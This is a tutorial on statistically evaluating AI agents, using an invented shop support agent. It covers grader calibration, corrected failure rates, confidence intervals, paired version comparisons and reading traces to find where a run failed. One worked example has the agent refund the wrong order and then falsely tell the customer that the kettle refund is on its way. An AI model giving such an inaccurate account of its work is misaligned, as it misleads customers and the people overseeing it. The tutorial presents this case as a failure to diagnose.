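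To calibrate this grader, the team compares its flags with labels from support managers who can apply the written rule consistently. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity (Se), which is the share of wrong-order trials it flags, and its specificity (Sp), which is the share of all other trials it leaves unflagged. The managers have to label some unflagged trials too, because the grader's misses are among them.

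The team needs separate development and test labels. It uses the development labels to improve the grader's prompt, choose examples for the prompt and set any threshold, and the test labels only to measure the finished grader. If the team tried ten prompts and reported the best result on the same labels, part of that result would be luck. Jarmak warns against splitting the labels at random, because closely related cases can end up in both sets. The shop should put all trials of the kettle task and its variants in the same set.

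In the invented example, the test labels cover 40 wrong-order trials and 100 others. The grader flags 34 of the 40, so its sensitivity is 0.85. It leaves 95 of the 100 others unflagged, so its specificity is 0.95.

Raw agreement, the share of trials on which the grader and the managers agree, is a poor substitute for these numbers when failures are rare. If 2% of trials involve the wrong order, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the managers 98% of the time. The shop's grader would agree only 94.8% of the time, even though it catches most of the failures.

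Raw agreement can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a rule. Grader A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while grader B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had the higher raw agreement, at 90% against 85%, but Collot and colleagues prefer A because its sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) have the higher sum. They show that a grader multiplies any real difference between two agents by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. However, A raised 133 false alarms to B's 69, so a team that has to read every flagged response might still choose B.

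Jarmak also recommends testing a grader on pairs of cases that differ by a single serious error. The shop could copy the trace of a correct refund, change the order number in the refund call and its result, and leave the confident closing message unchanged. A grader that passes both versions is probably relying on the message.

### Correcting the measured rate

The finished grader flags "wrong order" in 73 of the shop's 500 trials, or 14.6%. This figure includes false alarms and leaves out the cases the grader missed. The team can estimate the true rate if it knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

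Let *p* be the true share of wrong-order trials and *q* the share the grader flags. The grader correctly flags a share Se × *p* of all trials. It also flags a fraction 1 − Sp of the remaining trials by mistake. Adding the two gives

*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* = (Se + Sp − 1) × *p* + (1 − Sp)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

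For the shop, this is (0.146 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.096 / 0.80 = 12.0%, or 60 of the 500 trials. The corresponding counts show where the 73 flags come from.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Other trials | 22 | 418 | 440 |
| All trials | 73 | 427 | 500 |

The raw rate is too high because the 22 false alarms outnumber the 9 misses. If wrong orders were much more common, the misses would outnumber the false alarms and the raw rate would be too low. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which 22 flags are wrong, so the team still has to read the flagged traces before acting on them.

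Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive case, so sensitivity and specificity swap when the aim is to count failures.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

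The team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of labels, and that uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Adapted to the shop's case, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of *p* is approximately

[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of graded trials, *m*₁ is the number of labelled wrong-order trials and *m*₀ is the number of other labelled trials. For the shop, *n* = 500, *m*₁ = 40 and *m*₀ = 100. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

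| Estimate | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials flagged | 14.6% | 11.5% to 17.7% |
| Corrected, if Se and Sp were known exactly | 12.0% | 8.1% to 15.9% |
| Corrected, with Se and Sp from 140 labels | 12.0% | 5.7% to 18.3% |

These intervals treat the 500 trials as independent. Repeated trials of the same task tend to have similar results, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

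Most of the uncertainty from the labels comes from specificity, because the grader could raise a false alarm in 88% of the trials. Labelling another 100 ordinary trials would reduce the margin from 6.3 to about 5.4 percentage points, while labelling another 40 wrong-order trials would reduce it only to about 6.2. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

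The managers could also estimate the rate without the model grader. If they labelled 140 trials chosen at random and found the wrong order in about 12% of them, the margin would be about 5.4 points, narrower than the corrected estimate's 6.3 points. Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. They tested seven language models as graders, and none was accurate enough to make calibrating it a better use of human labels than estimating the result directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The model grader is useful to the shop mainly because it can grade every later version of the agent, as long as its error rates stay the same.

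### Where the correction breaks down

The formula requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1. At exactly 1, the grader flags good and bad trials at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Just above 1, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. A sum below 1 means the grader flags good trials at a higher rate than bad ones, and the team should first check whether someone has reversed the labels.

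The formula can also give an impossible rate. If the grader flagged only 4% of trials for a later version of the agent, the corrected rate would be −1.25%, because the grader is expected to flag 5% of trials even when nothing is wrong. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0 and 1. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but if it is far below zero, the specificity estimate is probably out of date.

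When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the grader's true specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 73 flags would imply a wrong-order rate of 6.1%, about half the original estimate. The correction still works if wrong orders become more or less common, but it fails if the grader's error rates change. A new model behind the grader could change them, as could a new version of the agent that writes differently.

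Changes in the grader's error rates are especially misleading when a team compares two versions. Suppose a repair doesn't reduce wrong orders but makes the agent explain its choices more clearly, which raises the grader's specificity from 0.95 to 0.98. The share of flagged trials would fall from 14.6% to 12.0%. If the team still used the old calibration, the corrected rate would fall from 12.0% to 8.7%, so the correction would make the false improvement look larger.

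*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of a grader's error rates differing between models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a shared calibration put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Calibrating the grader separately for each model avoided this confident error, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful.

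Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts with an estimate from human labels of each model's own answers. It then adjusts the estimate by comparing the grader's verdicts on the full set with its verdicts on the labelled sample, adjusting less when the grader is poor. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with their intervals for each model, and making a weaker claim when these rates are low or differ between models. The shop would therefore need to label a new sample of trials after a repair, before using the model grader to decide whether wrong orders have become less common.

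## Estimating a pass rate and comparing two versions

The shop's agent passed 350 of 500 trials, or 70%. Another run, or a different 100 tasks of the same kind, would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples. For a share *p* of *n* independent trials, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.0 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 74% (1.96 standard errors either way), which is too narrow because the formula treats the 500 trials as if each came from a different task.

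### Why five trials of one task are not five tasks

An agent that has passed the kettle task four times will probably pass it a fifth time, and the fifth result adds little information about how the agent handles other requests. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike trials of the same task are, as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, when trials of the same task are no more alike than trials of different tasks, to 1, when every trial of a task gives the same result.

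With *m* trials per task, the correlation multiplies the variance of the pass rate by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Statisticians call this the design effect. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect for the shop is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Tripling the variance raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.5 points and widens the 95% interval from about ±4 to ±7 points. The 500 trials give about as much precision as 167 independent ones.

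A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested two models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and several steps of reasoning. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and question difficulty. For the shop, the two ends of that range would give margins of ±6.0 and ±8.1 points.

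The team can get the right interval without knowing *ρ*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the trials of each task and computing the standard error from those averages. The shop would divide the standard deviation of its 100 task averages by √100.

Variants of one task cause the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it with school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across samples of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. An interval that ignored the templates was about the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

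If the shop's 100 tasks were five variants each of 20 complaints, and the task averages within a complaint had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple again and the margin would reach ±12 points. The team should then average by complaint. This correction is unreliable with very few groups, because they show too little about how much groups differ. Some groupings matter much less. In SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that a task's code repository typically explained only about 3% of the variation in results.

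### More tasks or more trials

Suppose instead that each of the shop's tasks comes from a separate incident. The variance of the pass rate is then

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *m*)

where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of trials per task, *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the variance between trials of the same task. Extra trials reduce only the part that contains *W*, while extra tasks reduce both parts. With a pass rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.5, *B* and *W* are both 0.105.

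| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±6.7 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | ±6.4 points |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | ±4.9 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.0 points |

For a fixed number of trials, more tasks always give a more precise pass rate. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that four trials on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of ten. They assume a correlation of about 0.83 between trials of the same task, which is higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be 65%. But a good task can take hours to write, while another trial takes only computing time. A team that can't write more tasks can still add trials, though at correlations this high it would gain little beyond five per task.

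Running more trials per task helps when the team wants to know only about these 100 tasks. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, and five trials per task give a margin of ±2.8 points. More trials also help the team measure consistency and compare versions.

Lowering the temperature changes the agent, so it is not a substitute for running more trials. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. If customers will use the agent at the higher setting, the team should test it at that setting.

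### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures show how consistent the agent is on each task. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials passes, and the other is pass^k, the chance that all *k* pass. The team averages each measure over the whole set. Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where unit tests can pick out the attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent has to be reliable.

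If *c* of a task's *n* trials pass, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Suppose the agent passes the kettle task in three of five trials. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, three contain two passes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2, which is too high on average because it allows the same passing trial to count twice. With *k* = 5 and only five trials, each task can contribute only 0% or 100%, so more trials would give a steadier estimate.

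The shop's 70% could correspond to very different levels of consistency.

| How the tasks behave | Pass rate | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 70% of the time | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| Tasks vary, with a correlation of 0.5 | 70% | 47% | 89% |
| 70 tasks always pass and 30 never do | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle row assumes that the tasks' pass rates follow a beta distribution, a standard way to model varying probabilities. Raising the average pass rate to the power *k* gives the lowest possible pass^k, which equals the actual pass^k only if every task has the same pass rate.

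Real agents can be far from this limit. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed about 61% of trials on the retail tasks of *τ-bench*, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had passed every task 61% of the time, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated on some of the tasks.

The ordinary pass rate is the chance that a shop customer who makes one request gets the right result. The shop can use pass^5 to estimate how many kinds of request its agent handles dependably. Pass@5 is of little use to the shop, because the wrong refund has already gone out by the time the agent tries again. Reporting the best of several runs has a similar weakness. In *SaaS-Bench*, two models had the same best score of 0.80 on one task, but one of them could not reproduce it.

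### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the team changes the agent's prompt and wants to know whether the new version is better. If it tested the two versions on different sets of 100 tasks, each pass rate would have a margin of about ±7 points and the difference between them would have a margin of almost ±10. It can do better by running both versions on the same tasks and subtracting the results task by task. A hard task tends to lower both results, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out. In symbols,

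Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

where *A* and *B* are the two pass rates and the covariance, Cov, is positive when the versions find the same tasks hard. If the versions' task averages had a correlation of 0.7, the margin for the difference would fall to ±5.4 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard. Pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of about two.

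Both versions must receive tasks that are identical in content as well as in name. Jarmak rejected the pairing in one planned experiment because one system would have received a transformed copy of the code repository and the other would have received the original.

The simplest paired comparison uses one trial per task. In this invented example, the pass rate rises from 70% to 80%.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
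|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 64 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 16 | 14 |

The 78 tasks with the same result under both versions don't show which version is better. If the new prompt made no difference, each of the other 22 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the probability, *p*, of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other,

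*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *s*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*)

where *s* is the smaller of *b* and *c*. For the shop, *p* is 0.052. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05, so a rise of 10 points on 100 tasks falls just short. A common approximation to the test gives 0.033, which would put the result on the other side of the line. The difference matters most when few tasks change. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, fewer than ten items changed in 20 of 114 comparisons.

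The same rise could be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many tasks improved and how many got worse. If ten had improved and none had got worse, *p* would be 0.002. If 30 had improved and 20 had got worse, it would be 0.20. A report of the change should therefore include both counts.

The six apparent regressions may not be real. If the shop ran the old version twice, with one trial per task and a correlation of 0.5, about 21 of the 100 tasks would change result by chance. The new version changed 22, which is about the same number, so only the uneven split between improvements and regressions suggests that it is better.

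A test of the overall rate would also miss real gains on some cases that are offset by losses on others. In simulations for *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in medical agents, the paired test rarely detected effects that went in opposite directions on different cases.

With five trials per task, the team can subtract the old prompt's average pass rate from the new prompt's on each task and compute the standard error from the 100 differences. It should not enter 500 pairs into McNemar's test, because trials of the same task are related. The extra trials help more in this comparison than in estimating a single pass rate. If the new prompt has a similar effect on every task, moving from one trial to five reduces the margin for the difference from about ±9 to ±4 points.

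Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, with most of the lead coming from an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. After three repeats of each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

These calculations don't account for differences in the conditions the versions run under. Anthropic found that giving an agent five times as much memory raised its score on a set of SWE-bench problems by 1.54 points. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but did not measure the effect. It recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and match. The shop can avoid much of this problem by alternating trials of the old and new versions on the same machines.

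### How small a change a set can detect

The team should decide before a comparison what size of improvement would matter, then check whether its set could detect it. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a real change of that size would give a significant result 80% of the time. For one trial per task, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable change as approximately

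2.8 × √(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the share of tasks whose result changes in either direction and *n* is the number of tasks. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power.

| Tasks | If 10% of tasks change | If 22% change | If 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 19 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points | 18 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |

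One entry is "None" because 10% of 50 tasks is five, and even if all five improved, the exact *p* would be 0.0625. Significance requires at least six changes in the same direction, which also limits what slightly larger sets can detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that with 60 tasks, six changes amount to 10 points. On a set of that size, an agent that truly improved on 5% of tasks, with no losses, would have a 7.9% chance of producing a significant result. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks. If 22% of tasks changed result, as in the shop's example, detecting a net gain of 5 points would take about 690 tasks.

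Even very large sets may not separate similar systems. Kotawala found that the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were too few to separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten at this standard. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number of inseparable pairs to six.

Running more trials per task can partly make up for a small set. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example assumes values for the variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. Results from two versions of one agent may be more strongly correlated, in which case extra trials would help more.

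Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times a team would need to run all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to detect a difference between two agents on those particular tasks. With the typical variation they observed, each agent would need two runs to detect a difference of 5 points, nine for 2 points, and 36 (18,000 trials) for 1 point.

When a set is too small, its significant results tend to exaggerate the gain. With 22 changed tasks, the shop needs a split of at least 17 to 5, or a rise of 12 points, for *p* to fall below 0.05. If the true gain were 5 points, any significant gain it measured would be more than twice the true one. A borderline result may also be hard to reproduce. Even if the new prompt adds 10 points, a repeat with 100 new tasks would give a *p* below 0.05 only about half the time.

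A non-significant result does not show that the two versions are equal. To claim that a change did no harm, the team needs an interval that excludes any drop in pass rate large enough to matter. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) treats two conditions as equivalent only if a 90% interval for their difference lies within ±5 points, a limit set before the main runs. With one trial on each of 100 tasks, the shop's interval would be too wide to meet that standard.

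### Small samples and rare failures

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 20 trials, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though an agent that sometimes fails could also pass all 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

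They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval is

[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed pass rate and *z* is 1.96. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* passes and *f* failures, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Standard software computes both.

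| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 59% to 98% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 78% |

All three methods assume independent trials, so they don't account for repeated tasks. As a rough remedy, the shop can divide its counts by the design effect and treat 350 of 500 as 117 of 167. Bowyer and colleagues got the best results with a Bayesian model that included the groups directly.

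When a team sees no failures in *n* trials, it can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting the chance of *n* clean trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p*. After 60 trials without a refund on the wrong order, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. It would need 300 clean trials to lower the limit to about 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to about 0.1%.

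Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. For example, a trial with a customer who has only one order can't show whether the agent confuses orders. Repeated trials of the same task also count for less than independent ones. If the 60 clean trials were five attempts at each of 12 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they would be equivalent to about 20 independent trials, and the limit would be roughly 15%.

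Comparing two low rates takes even more trials. A team would need about 2,300 independent trials of each version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% with 80% power. For a rare but serious failure, it may be more practical to write tasks that provoke the failure often and measure the change on those.

### Testing many failure classes at once

After a repair, the team may want to test whether each class of failure has become more or less common. If nothing has changed and the team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false finding, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that reported only the class with the lowest *p*-value would often be reporting a difference due to chance.

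The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 classes a result would need a *p* below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest *p* with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p* that exceeds its threshold. Suppose five classes have *p* values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. The Holm thresholds begin at 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the classes with 0.004 and 0.011 are significant and the one with 0.03 is not. Only the class with 0.004 would be significant under Bonferroni, and three classes would be significant without correction.

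The correction has little effect when the differences are large. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) compared a model for planning scientific work with a general language model on ten types of decision, using three training runs. Of the 30 tests, 28 were significant without a correction and 26 with Holm's. Small differences in rare classes are much less likely to remain significant, since a rare class may appear in only a few tasks.

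The team can keep more power by naming in advance the one class that the repair should reduce and testing only that class at the 5% level. It can still look at the other classes, but should check any surprising change with new trials. It should also fix the number of trials beforehand, because rerunning a comparison until *p* falls below 0.05 is another way of running many tests and reporting only the most favorable result.

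## Reading a trace to find where a run went wrong

Before the shop's team can fix anything, it has to read the traces of the 150 failed trials and find the step where each one went wrong.

### What a trace has to contain

The refund record by itself proves that the agent refunded the toaster, but doesn't explain why. Each gap in the trace leaves at least two explanations possible.

| Missing from the trace | Explanations the team can't tell apart |
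|---|---|
| Exact input to each model call | The model misread the list of orders, or the harness cut the list short and the model saw only the toaster |
| Tool arguments | The agent sent the toaster's order number, or it sent the kettle's and the tool refunded the wrong order |
| Tool results | The agent confused two correct records, or the lookup tool returned the kettle's name with the toaster's number |
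| Errors and retries | The agent chose the toaster at once, or it tried the kettle, got an error and moved on to the other order |
| State changes | The refund went through, or the tool confirmed a refund that the database never recorded |
| Versions | The current agent has the fault, or an earlier prompt had it and someone has since fixed it |
| Timing | The agent ignored the lookup result, or it issued the refund before the result arrived |

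The exact input to the model is easy to lose because the harness rebuilds it for each call from the prompt, the memory and recent messages, and may shorten or drop older content. A conversation log can therefore include text that the model never received.

Changes to outside systems need their own records too. Jarmak describes an agent that asks an outside service to create a support ticket, which the service does, but the agent's process crashes before saving the response. The transcript may show only an unanswered request, so nobody can tell from it whether a retry would create a second ticket. With a refund, a retry could pay the customer twice. Jarmak recommends separate records for sending the call, its effect on the outside system and saving the result, each linked to the step that caused it. The work cited for this design includes no controlled comparison with plain transcripts, so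 the argument for it depends on what people can learn from such records.

Traces of systems with several agents need more fields. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds the identity of each agent, the calls between agents, and the decisions of guardrails, which are automatic checks that can block an action. A typical run in that study had tens to a few hundred recorded operations. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, also lists the permissions in force and any plans or reasons the agent wrote down.

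Wang and colleagues point out that more detail in a trace does not always help. A trace could hold thousands of timestamps and token counts but no order number. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests this by removing particular kinds of information from traces, such as state or the agent's identity, and measuring which diagnoses are still possible. The shop could run a small version of this test by hiding one field in the trace of a failure it has already diagnosed and asking a colleague to find the cause.

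### Shared formats and what they leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI arrange a run as a tree of spans, each recording one timed operation. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and the spans below it cover individual model calls and tool calls. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the coding assistant VS Code Copilot exports traces in this form, and Claude Code's support is in beta.

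Default traces omit most of what the shop needs. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because this content is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A default trace of the toaster refund would show a lookup, then a refund, and how long each took, but not the order number. The shop can safely turn on full recording for test runs with invented customers. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

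Jarmak notes that even with every option turned on, the conventions do not require enough information to reconstruct an application's state. The shop would have to add its own record of what each refund call changed. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them from it by 21 August.

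The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, or ATIF, is designed to hold the full history of a run in a single file, which Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes as containing user messages, agent responses, tool executions and feedback from the environment. The Go programming language project has a package for reading these files. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* warns that moving a run from one agent to another through ATIF may lose system messages and details specific to one agent. If a lost system message contained the shop's refund policy, a reader of the converted trace could not tell whether the agent had broken it, so the team should keep the original file as well.

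No trace format has yet become a common standard for diagnosis. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found few formats that cover reasoning, tool calls, memory and changes to outside systems together. *Annotrace* (2026), a program for labelling the steps of a trace by hand, needs converters for six formats.

### First error, decisive step and first unrecoverable failure

Two careful readers can disagree about where a run went wrong even when the trace is complete. In the following invented trial, the customer again wants a refund for the cracked kettle, and the shop cannot reverse a refund once the tool has issued it.

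| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports the cracked kettle and gives an email address | |
| 2 | The agent misspells the address and the lookup tool finds no customer | First error |
| 3 | The agent corrects the spelling and receives the kettle and toaster orders | |
| 4 | The agent notes the toaster's order number as the one to refund | Decisive step |
| 5 | The agent checks that this order is still within the return period | |
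| 6 | The agent refunds the toaster | First unrecoverable failure |
| 7 | The agent tells the customer that the money for the kettle is on its way | |

The first error is the earliest wrong step, whether or not the agent later recovers. Here it is the misspelt address. The agent corrected it immediately, so the run would have failed even without that mistake.

The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, express this with a counterfactual formula. Let *τ* be the failed run and *τ*ₜ the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Then

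Δ(*t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0, and Δ(*t*) = 0 otherwise

The decisive step is the smallest *t* for which Δ(*t*) = 1. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have led to a refund on the kettle, so Δ is 1 for both and step 4 is decisive. Correcting step 7 would have given the customer an honest message but left the toaster refunded. In systems with several agents, the formula also identifies the agent that acted at step *t*.

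The definition depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would remove every later mistake, so correcting the misspelt address would make the run succeed and the first error would always be decisive. The definition is more useful if the later actions respond to the correction but keep any mistakes that do not depend on it. A reader can only estimate what the agent would have done, unless the team reruns the trial from the corrected step.

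Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look for the first unrecoverable failure. In the example this is the refund at step 6, because until then the agent could still have noticed its mistake. But they also describe their target as the earliest failure from which the agent "does not recover", which would be step 4, since the agent never corrected its note. The two definitions identify different steps whenever an agent has a chance to fix an error and doesn't take it, so a team should write down which one it uses.

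Labels for the same failed run can be many steps apart. Zhang and colleagues labelled a failed run by Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, at step 3, where the web-browsing agent failed to reach some documents. Barke and colleagues re-examined the run and chose step 33. By then the system had switched to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a document and then tried to open it at a location that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues argue that the system recovered from step 3, so that step was not the cause. But step 3 may still fit the counterfactual definition, because the system might never have needed the file-reading agent if the browsing agent had reached the documents.

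Such disagreements should be less common in short runs, because the definitions usually agree when a trace has only one failure. Barke and colleagues found 52 failures in 39 failed customer-service traces (1.3 per trace), compared with 295 in the 44 traces from Magentic-One (6.7 per trace).

The choice of definition also affects which repair a team considers. A team that locates the error at step 2, where the email address was misspelled, might have the harness copy the address from the customer's message. If it locates the error at step 4, it might display item names more clearly beside the order numbers. If it locates the error at step 6, it might add a check that compares the item in the refund call with the item in the complaint.

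### When no single step is decisive

In another invented trial, the agent finds the right order but makes two unrelated mistakes. At step 4 it refunds the price of the kettle without the delivery charge, and at step 6 it cancels the toaster order, which the customer wanted to keep. The task requires a full refund and no other change.

Correcting step 4 alone would leave the toaster cancelled, and correcting step 6 alone would leave the refund short. The run fails either way, so Δ is 0 for every step and the trial has no decisive step. Step 4 is still the first error and the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover.

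The shop should record both mistakes and note that the trial would still fail if only one were corrected. Zhang and colleagues asked their experts to name one agent and one step for every failure, so their labels can't be used to count failures like this one.

### Working back from the failed check

For most failed trials, it is quickest to start from the criterion the trial failed. In the seven-step example, the grader reports a missing refund on the kettle and an unwanted one on the toaster. The reader traces this to the refund call at step 6 and checks what information the call relied on. It used an order number from the agent's note at step 4, which the agent had taken from the lookup result at step 3. The lookup result correctly labelled the number as the toaster's, so the error first appears in the note, and the reader marks step 4. If the lookup tool had mislabelled the order, the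 reader would have gone on to check the tool and its data.

To check the suspected step, Jarmak suggests asking whether the failure could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same. If not, the step is a plausible cause. If it could, the step may only be a symptom, or the trace may hold too little information to decide. The reader should leave the cause unresolved if the trace holds too little information.

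Some failures are omissions, so no step in the trace records them. If the agent issues a refund without ever checking the return period, the reader can mark the refund call, because that was the last point at which the check would have helped.

The reader then records the step, the evidence and a plain description. For the example, the entry might be:

- **Step:** 4
- **Evidence:** the lookup result at step 3 lists the number as the toaster's, and the note at step 4 marks it for refund
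- **Description:** the agent chose the wrong order from a list of two

A label such as "reasoning error" would be too broad, because it would also fit an agent that miscalculated the return period. The entry should also include how confident the reader is in the label. The three experts who labelled traces for Zhang and colleagues marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed.

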